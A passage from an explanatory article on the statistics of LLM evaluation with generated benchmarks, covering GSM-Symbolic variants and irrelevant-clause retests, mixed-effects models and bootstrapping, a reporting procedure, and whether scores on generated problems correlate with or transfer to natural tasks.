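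Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested the effect of larger numbers. They made 250 templates from GSM8K questions and generated 1,000 instances of each with numbers up to 99, and another 1,000 with numbers up to 9,999. The best of their six models, Llama 3.1 70B, solved 97.2% of the original questions, 88.8% of the instances with numbers up to 99, and 52.1% of those with numbers up to 9,999. A language model then sorted the errors into calculation mistakes and reasoning mistakes. On average, calculation mistakes made up 25% of errors on the originals and 72% on the problems with the largest numbers. But reasoning mistakes also became more common, rising from about 10% of all solutions to 19%. So larger numbers make the arithmetic harder and also seem to disrupt the choice of steps.

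### Two mixed-effects models

Długosz and colleagues had results for every question, so they could use a *mixed-effects model*, a statistical model that estimates an overall effect while allowing each template its own level of difficulty. They fitted it separately for each of 20 language models. In standard notation, the first formula is

Correct ~ Variant + (1 | Id).

In plain terms, whether an answer is correct depends on whether the question is a new variant and on which template it comes from. Written out, if P is the probability of a correct answer,

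ln[P/(1 − P)] = α + u<sub>t</sub> + βV.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On the right, α is the average level, u<sub>t</sub> is how much easier or harder template t is than average, and V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The number of interest is β, the effect of using a variant, and e<sup>β</sup> is the *odds ratio*. For the basic version of Gemma 2 9B, the odds ratio is 0.43. At that ratio, a template with 70% accuracy on the original question falls to about 50% on variants, but one with 99% accuracy falls only to about 98%.

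The second formula adds the size of the numbers:

Correct ~ Variant + γ<sub>c</sub> + (1 | Id),

or

ln[P/(1 − P)] = α + u<sub>t</sub> + βV + δγ<sub>c</sub>.

To calculate γ<sub>c</sub>, Długosz and colleagues take the base-10 logarithm of each whole number written in digits in the question, add the logarithms, and subtract the average total over all questions. Ruth's problem contains 12, 6 and 3, so its total before the subtraction is log(12 × 6 × 3), or 2.33. With 120 boxes instead of 12, it would be 3.33. δ measures how accuracy changes as the numbers get larger, and β now measures the effect of a variant relative to an original with equally large numbers.

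To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers drew 100 templates at random with replacement, kept all the questions belonging to each, and fitted the formula again. They repeated this 2,000 times. Drawing whole templates, a form of *bootstrap*, preserves the clustering. Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop by the first formula:

| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio (p-value) | Odds ratio after adjusting for numbers (p-value) |
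|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 (< 0.001) | 0.31 (< 0.001) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 (0.013) | 0.59 (0.239) |
| Gemma 2 9B, basic version | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 (0.024) | 0.40 (0.013) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 (0.025) | 0.66 (0.207) |
| Llama 3 8B, basic version | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 (0.026) | 0.45 (0.013) |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 (0.030) | 0.49 (0.081) |
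| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 (0.042) | 0.49 (0.046) |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 (0.043) | 0.58 (0.133) |

If none of 20 models has a real drop, testing each at the 5% level still produces one false alarm on average. The *Holm–Bonferroni correction* guards against this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. Only Phi-2's drop is significant after this correction.

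Długosz and colleagues also confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers. The share of numbers below a given value differs by up to 12 percentage points between the originals and the variants. The reported p-value for this shift, below 0.001, is too small because the test treats numbers from the same template as independent, but the toy question shows how such a shift arises. After they adjusted for the numbers, the drop remained significant for four of the eight models.

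Larger numbers don't necessarily fully explain the other four. Gemma 2B's p-value crossed the 5% threshold even though its odds ratio barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.49. The explanation is more convincing for Phi-3.5-mini, whose ratio moved much closer to 1.

The drop also depended on the prompt. Długosz and colleagues tried four alternative prompts on the eight models, two in ordinary language and two that asked for a short program, which a computer then ran. For five of the models, the drop wasn't significant with any of the four. Phi-2's drop of 20 points also disappeared when it wrote programs, and in one case it did slightly better on the variants. This suggests that it mainly struggled with calculation, although it had also returned many empty replies to the original prompt.

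The models still show a modest general tendency to score lower on the variants. Nineteen of the 20 did so, and the average drop over all 20 was 5.3 points. However, the larger numbers in the variants probably explain part of this drop, and because the models were all tested on variants of the same original questions, their results amount to much less than 20 independent confirmations. Only Phi-2 shows strong evidence of a drop when considered alone, and calculation errors seem to explain much of it. The data don't support a general conclusion that language models can't reason, and they don't rule out leakage of the original questions. Długosz and colleagues tested only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and they didn't test the versions with added clauses.

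### Irrelevant clauses and newer models

The GSM-NoOp drops are far too large to be due to chance. Ivanova and colleagues found them significant for all 25 models and considered them the most interesting results in the paper. The dispute here is about whether the added clauses are really irrelevant.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a March 2026 retest with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple never released the GSM-NoOp questions, so Opus 4.6 made new ones by writing an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, 10 from every template. Of these, 945 were usable. The drop in accuracy on them was almost the same as in the original paper, where GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%.

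Another model, GPT-5.5, then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and kept only 117 of the 945 questions. It kept a clause about some of the boys in a group being siblings of some of the girls, which can't change a count of children. It rejected one about a reviewer reclassifying three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which could well change the total. On the 117 remaining questions, the models scored only 0 to 2 points lower with the clauses than without them, a difference that wasn't distinguishable from zero in the post's analysis.

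In this retest, models mostly went wrong when the clause might reasonably have mattered. A reader may well assume that a question mentions a fact for a reason, so some of the "wrong" answers are sensible readings of an unclear question. Most of the clauses made their problems not well-defined in this way, even though Opus 4.6 had been instructed to write irrelevant ones.

The result is less decisive about the original benchmark. Nobody outside Apple can check how many of its clauses were ambiguous, and some of the published examples are quite clear. One asks how much Liam should pay *now* for school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, but o1-preview calculated last year's total. The filter may also have removed fair questions, since a language model misled by a clause may label it ambiguous. A second check by Opus 4.6 kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the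 two models agreed poorly about which to keep. But the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection, which makes the finding more convincing.

With 117 questions, the retest can rule out a drop of 30 points but not one of a few points. At 95% accuracy, the standard error of a single score is 2 points, even without clustering. The retest gives no reason to think that Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 are easily distracted by plainly irrelevant clauses, and it doesn't cover models released after March 2026. A better test would involve having people judge whether each clause is relevant before any model answers, then publishing all the questions with those judgements.

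### A reporting procedure

1. **State what the score describes.** Decide before testing whether the claim covers only these templates or others like them. For the second, treat the templates as the sample, and describe how they were chosen.
2. **Run a pilot.** Estimate ρ and the standard deviation of the differences between models on each template. Use them to choose the number of templates and instances, and write down the smallest difference the test can reliably detect.
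3. **Use the same instances for every model.** Keep the prompts, token limits and checker the same too. If several replies to each instance are affordable, average them before doing anything else.
4. **Calculate the error from template averages.** For equal numbers of instances per template, take the standard deviation of the template averages and divide by √T. Otherwise, use a bootstrap that draws whole templates. If the score includes a correction for checker errors, repeat the correction in every draw.
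5. **Report paired differences.** Give each difference with its 95% interval, and don't judge it by whether the two models' separate intervals overlap. In the example above, the intervals for A and B overlap widely, yet A's lead is significant.
6. **Treat the original questions as a sample.** When comparing them with regenerated ones, confirm that every template can produce its original, and compare the sizes of the numbers. If these differ, change the ranges and run the test again. Adjusting for the difference afterwards is second best.
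7. **Use a mixed-effects model for more complicated comparisons.** It can handle number size, length and unequal groups together. Check the result with a bootstrap. Długosz and colleagues found that a single fit and the bootstrap disagreed about significance for 14 of 132 estimates.
8. **Count all the comparisons.** Report every model and version tested, with p-values before and after correcting for their number.
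9. **Test a claim of "no difference" separately.** A difference that isn't significant may simply be too small for the test to detect. Choose in advance how small a difference would be unimportant, say 2 points, and claim equality only if the whole interval lies within that margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses such limits and also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference that appears must be noise.
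10. **Publish the result for every instance.** Include its template, seed, parameters, reply and verdict. With such a file, Ivanova and colleagues could have run a paired test in 2024 instead of working from averages.

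## What a score says about problems outside the generator

Suppose a model solves 95% of fresh apple-box problems. An evaluator might make any of three claims on the strength of that result, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on this distribution | The model solves about 95% of problems from this template and these ranges | A sound answer key and checker, and enough instances |
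| Sensitivity to a parameter | Its errors increase once there are more than 15 boxes | Problems that differ only in that parameter |
| General ability | It is good at word problems, or at reasoning | Results on problems that this generator didn't produce |

A well-built generator can supply all the evidence for claims about its own distribution and parameters, but a claim about general ability needs evidence from outside the generator. Researchers offer evidence of correlation, where models that score higher on the generated test also score higher on other tests, and of transfer, where training a model on generated problems improves its results on other problems.

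### Correlation with natural tasks

Scores on generated problems often correlate very highly with scores on problems from outside the generator. *Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that accept images on 1,000 generated game problems and 400 tasks based on real photographs and videos, such as following the assembly of furniture. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.935. The researchers chose real tasks that seemed to need the same kinds of reasoning as the games, so the figure doesn't describe visual tasks in general.

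The models ranged from very small ones to some of the strongest available, and their game scores ran from about 8% to 74%. Most tests would separate models that far apart. These are the six with the highest game scores, with overall figures calculated from the paper's results for each group of tasks:

| Model | Games | Real-world tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 61% |
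| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40% | 56% |

The correlation among these six is only about 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Qwen3.8-27B by 24 points on the games but by only about one point on the real tasks. Six models and 400 real tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and any correlation shrinks when the models are more alike. But people choosing a model are usually deciding between strong ones, and the figure of 0.935 doesn't help much with that choice.

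A high correlation may also come from general ability rather than from the skill that both tests are meant to measure. Let x be the score on the generated test, y the score on natural tasks and z general ability. The *partial correlation* estimates how closely x and y would agree among models of equal general ability:

r<sub>xy·z</sub> = (r<sub>xy</sub> − r<sub>xz</sub>r<sub>yz</sub>) / √[(1 − r<sub>xz</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>yz</sub>²)].

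If both tests correlated at 0.95 with general ability, a correlation of 0.935 between them would fall to 0.33 after controlling for general ability. If both correlated at 0.9 with it, the partial correlation would be 0.66. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers measure general ability.

Across 17 open models, scores on *SYNCR* (2026), a test of reasoning across several simulated videos, had rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.92 with scores on two tasks using real footage. The correlations were 0.78 and 0.87 after accounting for model size, which the paper uses as a substitute for general ability. Size is a rough substitute, since in Liu and colleagues' results a newer model with 4 billion parameters beat an older one with 30 billion. The SYNCR paper acknowledges that a general skill at understanding video could explain the correlations.

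Such a general factor seems to be strong in language models too. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models the same training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. A single factor then accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, although the benchmarks ranged from grammar to medicine. Scores on two tests can therefore be closely correlated even when the tests share little subject matter.

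*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) uses a better control, although it studies existing commonsense tests rather than generated ones. It controls for scores on tests of grammar, science and general knowledge, and checks whether commonsense scores improve predictions for model families that weren't used to fit the prediction formula. The commonsense scores were uneven predictors. Developers of generated benchmarks could run the same analysis.

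Agreement with some outside tests and not others is also informative. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) introduces AutumnBench, which tests how well models learn the workings of small artificial worlds. AutumnBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with scores on a test of repairing real software and 0.26 with scores on competition mathematics, as the researchers had expected. But the reported significance level suggests that they compared fewer than ten models, and with so few, a correlation of 0.26 is compatible with a strong relationship or none.

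Deveci and colleagues found less consistent correlations when they compared 12 model configurations on ArgGYM and on other tests of reasoning with exceptions. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.82, even though all these tests are supposed to measure related skills. This is partly because some of the other tests hardly separate the models. On LogicBench, for example, all 12 configurations scored between 81.7% and 85.5%, so their order there is largely noise.

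Even a high correlation may hold only for averages. In *YourBench* (2025), a language model wrote new questions on seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. The models' average scores on the old and new questions correlated at 0.96, but their scores on individual subjects correlated at only 0.38. Some of that difference arises because averaging removes noise. Still, a user who wanted the best model for one subject couldn't rely on the new questions to find it.

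Two sets of scores can also be strongly correlated but differ in level. *SciCoQA* (2026) tests whether models can find discrepancies between scientific papers and their code. It reports a correlation of 0.94 between models' scores on real discrepancies and their scores on ones the researchers planted. It recommends using the planted ones to rank models and the real ones to measure how many discrepancies a model finds.

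Sometimes even the ranking doesn't carry over. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) studied systems that look up documents before answering. Questions written by a model produced much the same ranking of search settings as human questions did, but inconsistent rankings of language models. The model-written questions were simpler and more specific, and may have favoured the model that wrote them. Template questions avoid that risk because no model writes them, but they can differ just as much from the questions people ask.

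### Transfer within Reasoning Gym

Training experiments can provide stronger evidence, because they change what a model has practised and leave its size and earlier training alone. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, by RLVR on several tasks from one category of Reasoning Gym. They then tested it on a task from the same category that they had left out, with three runs on the same 50 problems:

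| Category | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0% | 16.7% | 11.7 |
| Algorithms | 52.3% | 59.7% | 7.4 |
| Arithmetic | 89.7% | 96.0% | 6.3 |
| Cognition | 40.3% | 42.3% | 2.0 |
| Games | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.3 |

All five scores rose, so some transfer is likely. But with 50 problems, each problem is worth 2 points, and the cognition score rose by no more than that. The games result amounts to about five correct answers in 150 attempts, which is weak evidence for the paper's claim that training can "bootstrap entirely new reasoning capabilities". Each category also has only one test task, so the algebra result doesn't establish a gain in algebra in general.

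The gains between categories were often larger. Scores improved in 13 of the 16 pairings of training and test categories in the paper's table. Training on algorithms raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 points, although it had barely helped with a new game.

Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that skills such as following a procedure or satisfying constraints carry over to other subjects. But some of the gains could simply come from learning the correct answer format, which the training also rewarded. A checker can't give credit for an answer it can't find, so a model that starts at 0.8% in geometry may be failing because of its formatting. Training a second copy of the model with a reward for format alone would show how much of the improvement comes from formatting.

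### The gain on MATH

To look for transfer outside Reasoning Gym, Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on its algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks and tested them on all of GSM8K and MATH. The standard errors are in brackets:

| Model and test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K | 77.1% (1.16) | 77.6% (1.15) | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B on GSM8K | 76.2% (1.17) | 76.7% (1.16) | 0.5 |
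| Llama 3.2 3B on MATH | 45.1% (0.66) | 46.2% (0.67) | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B on MATH | 48.5% (0.68) | 58.2% (0.66) | 9.7 |

If the two scores in each row were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points on GSM8K and just under 1 point on MATH. Only Qwen's gain on MATH, at about ten standard errors, would then be clearly more than noise. The other three differences are at most 1.2 standard errors. A paired comparison might show that Llama's gain on MATH is real too. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

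Qwen's score rose, but the reason is unclear. Larger Qwen2.5 models can complete many MATH problems from their opening words, so training may have helped the 3-billion-parameter model recall answers. This is unconfirmed because Wu and colleagues didn't test that model. They also found that random rewards gave only marginal gains to an instruction-tuned Qwen model, and Stojanovski and colleagues used an instruction-tuned model too. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* discusses another possibility, that the mathematical version of Qwen2.5 had been trained on MATH problems with changed numbers.

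A reported gain may also be exaggerated because the untrained model's score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most had reported scores for the untrained models well below the official or standard ones. In several cases, the trained model was worse than the untrained model when correctly tested. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that many reported gains in mathematical reasoning didn't hold up under careful re-evaluation. The earlier reports cited in *ReSyn* (2026), that training on a few generated tasks improves performance in competition mathematics, may have the same problem.

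The gain on MATH is therefore weak evidence of transfer from generated problems. A better experiment would be to train one copy of Qwen with correct rewards, another with random rewards and a third with rewards for format alone, then test all three on newly written problems like those in MATH. If only the first copy improved, transfer would be the best explanation.

Lacombe and colleagues tested for transfer from an earlier stage of training by adding Reasoning Core problems to ordinary training text for models with fewer than 100 million parameters. The models then gave higher probability to the correct answers on 15 reasoning tests and became no worse at predicting ordinary text. But the added problems also increased the total amount of training, which could explain part of the improvement. Higher probability on the correct answers also doesn't necessarily mean that the models would answer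 more questions correctly.

### A large gain on ArgGYM and small gains elsewhere

Deveci and colleagues offer a clearer comparison, because they tested Qwen3.5-4B on 13 outside benchmarks as well as on ArgGYM. Training raised its success on held-out ArgGYM problems from 20.4% to 53.3%, a gain of 32.9 points (95% interval 30.5 to 35.3). The gain was almost as large, at 32.2 points, on levels above any in training. Most of the gain came from tasks that require the model to change a theory, for instance by adding a rule that defeats a claim. Success on those tasks rose from 24.4% to 80.0%, but only from 16.4% to 26.6% on tasks that require it to analyse a theory.

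The outside benchmarks moved far less:

| Benchmark | Subject | Before | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoardgameQA | Conflicting rules with priorities | 92.8 | +1.1 (0.8 to 1.5) |
| LogicNMR | Rules with exceptions | 94.1 | +1.4 (1.0 to 1.8) |
| δ-NLI | Evidence for or against a conclusion | 82.4 | +2.0 (1.5 to 2.5) |
| DEFREASING | Inherited properties with exceptions | 70.0 | +0.2 (−0.4 to 0.8) |
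| Belief-R | Revising a conclusion | 49.9 | −0.3 (−0.9 to 0.3) |
| LogicBench | Logic | 84.4 | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) |
| Multi-LogiEval | Logic in several steps | 75.6 | −0.8 (−1.8 to 0.3) |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 95.7 | +0.5 (−0.2 to 1.2) |
| MATH-500 | Harder mathematics | 98.0 | +0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3) |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 79.7 | +0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 74.4 | +5.4 (3.2 to 7.8) |
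| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 73.2 | +5.3 (3.5 to 7.0) |
| BBEH | Mixed reasoning | 48.3 | +2.6 (1.4 to 3.7) |

The three largest gains, in the last three rows, have little to do with arguments and exceptions. Much of the improvement came from the model learning to answer more briefly, so that it finished more answers within the token limit. That is useful, but it isn't the skill that ArgGYM is meant to teach. On GPQA Diamond, the token limit cut off 6.6% of replies before training and 1.5% after. On questions that the model finished both before and after training, the gain was 1.9 points for GPQA Diamond, with an interval that included zero, and 2.1 points for LiveCodeBench.

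Belief-R is the most informative case because it tests, in ordinary language, whether a model will give up a conclusion when new evidence warrants it. The model almost never did so, before or after training. It did gain 4.4 points on the deepest problems in BoardgameQA, which states its rules and priorities explicitly. Training on formal theories therefore seems to have helped most on problems whose text resembled a formal theory.

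Several of the outside tests had little room for improvement, since the untrained model already scored 98% on MATH-500. The experiment also covers just one training run of one small model. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks for agents that learn from experience, describes another problem with such experiments. A gain may only show that the model reused a template if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure, and the absence of a gain doesn't measure the model's ability to learn if training and test are unrelated. Before running an outside test, researchers should write down which parts of it the training could plausibly help with.

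Showing a model a solved example is a much weaker intervention than training, but its effects are just as uneven. When Liu and colleagues put one solved game before each real-world question, four models gained an average of 4.9 points on tasks about constraints and lost an average of 4.9 on tasks about fine visual detail. The models' average over all tasks fell by 1.3 points, even though scores on the games correlated strongly with scores on the real tasks.

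### After a model has practised on the generator

After a model trains on a family of generators, its scores on them no longer reliably predict its scores elsewhere. Training on ArgGYM raised Qwen3.5-4B's score there above those of much stronger models but hardly changed its scores on other tests. A correlation measured on models that had not trained on ArgGYM would therefore have greatly overestimated its other abilities.

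Claims about the generator's own problems remain valid. Researchers can still measure how a parameter affects the model's score, though the score may now drop where the training range ended rather than where the problems become hard.

Practice has a large effect on ordinary benchmarks too. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 models trained before and after November 2023. With the same amount of training compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers gave all the models the same additional practice on each type of task, the difference disappeared. They also reproduced the original gap by giving practice to only some of the older models, which makes practice a convincing explanation.

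Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to models trained for mathematical reasoning. Their practice begins with one question whose answer is known. The model then trains on the test questions without their answers and is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common reply. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reasoning training led the original model by an average of 27 points. After the original and the trained versions had the same practice, that lead almost vanished. Models trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept an advantage.

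Wang and Heckel infer that many reported gains reflect familiarity rather than reasoning. But their practice is reinforcement learning on mathematics questions, so it may have taught the original model some of the skills the other versions had already learned. The experiment shows that the original model could catch up quickly, but it doesn't fully separate familiarity from skill.

Equal practice is easier to arrange with a generator than with a fixed benchmark, because the generator can supply any amount of training data. An evaluator can train every model in the same way on the same 10,000 problems, then test the models on new ones. In Zhang and colleagues' study, equal practice raised the average agreement between the rankings on two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means identical rankings. *Leaderboard Incentives* gives a mathematical argument that, under certain conditions, requiring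 equal practice leads to a stable ranking by underlying quality, while ordinary leaderboards give developers no stable strategy.

This method requires access to the models' weights or a developer's training service, so an evaluator can't use it on every commercial model. It also measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's *potential*, meaning how good it is after preparation, while someone who plans to use a model unchanged needs to know how well it performs without that preparation.

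### The dispute over artificial problems

The case for generated tests is that they isolate a skill and expose failures that natural tests miss. The 12 configurations that scored within 4 points of each other on LogicBench ranged from 1.3% to 39.3% on ArgGYM. *XLGoBench* (2026) uses generated puzzles to compare how well models reason in different languages, and finds gaps only in very long problems. Few ordinary questions are that long, so an evaluator who used only those could easily miss the gaps.

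The case against procedurally generated benchmarks is that most work doesn't resemble a formal problem with stable rules. Deveci and colleagues give as examples a lawyer who reweighs competing reasons and a physician who has to decide with incomplete information. ArgGYM only partly addresses this objection, since its theories can change but the rules for judging them are fixed. Stojanovski and colleagues accept that generators have trouble with tasks that need extensive knowledge, creativity or free-form answers. Lacombe and colleagues think symbolic skills could plausibly transfer to legal or scientific reasoning, but they haven't tested this.

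Both sides are describing the fact that the apple-box template states how many boxes the truck damaged and what happens to the apples in them. A wrong answer therefore points to the arithmetic or to a misread sentence. A warehouse manager with a real delivery has to find the damaged boxes, notice that the invoice counts crates rather than boxes, and decide whether bruised apples are still fit to sell. The template removes all of these tasks, so success on it is no evidence that a model can do them.

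Failure can be more informative than success. If a model can't reliably work out 6 × (12 − 3) when the problem is clearly stated, it will probably also make mistakes when the same calculation is buried in invoices. Similarly, XLGoBench treats a language gap on its puzzles as a sign of a likely gap in real tasks, but doesn't treat equal scores as proof that no gap exists. This reasoning holds only if the real work needs the skill in the same form. A model that loses its place while listing thousands of Tower of Hanoi moves may never have to do so at work, where it can write a program instead.

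On present evidence, a generated benchmark whose scores correlate highly with scores on related natural tasks across many models can support the claim that it separates weak models from strong ones in roughly the same way as those tasks. It can't yet support fine distinctions between leading models. Claiming that it measures a general reasoning ability would require a correlation that remains after good controls for overall capability, and transfer that format, answer length and earlier exposure can't explain. None of the benchmarks discussed here has met both conditions.
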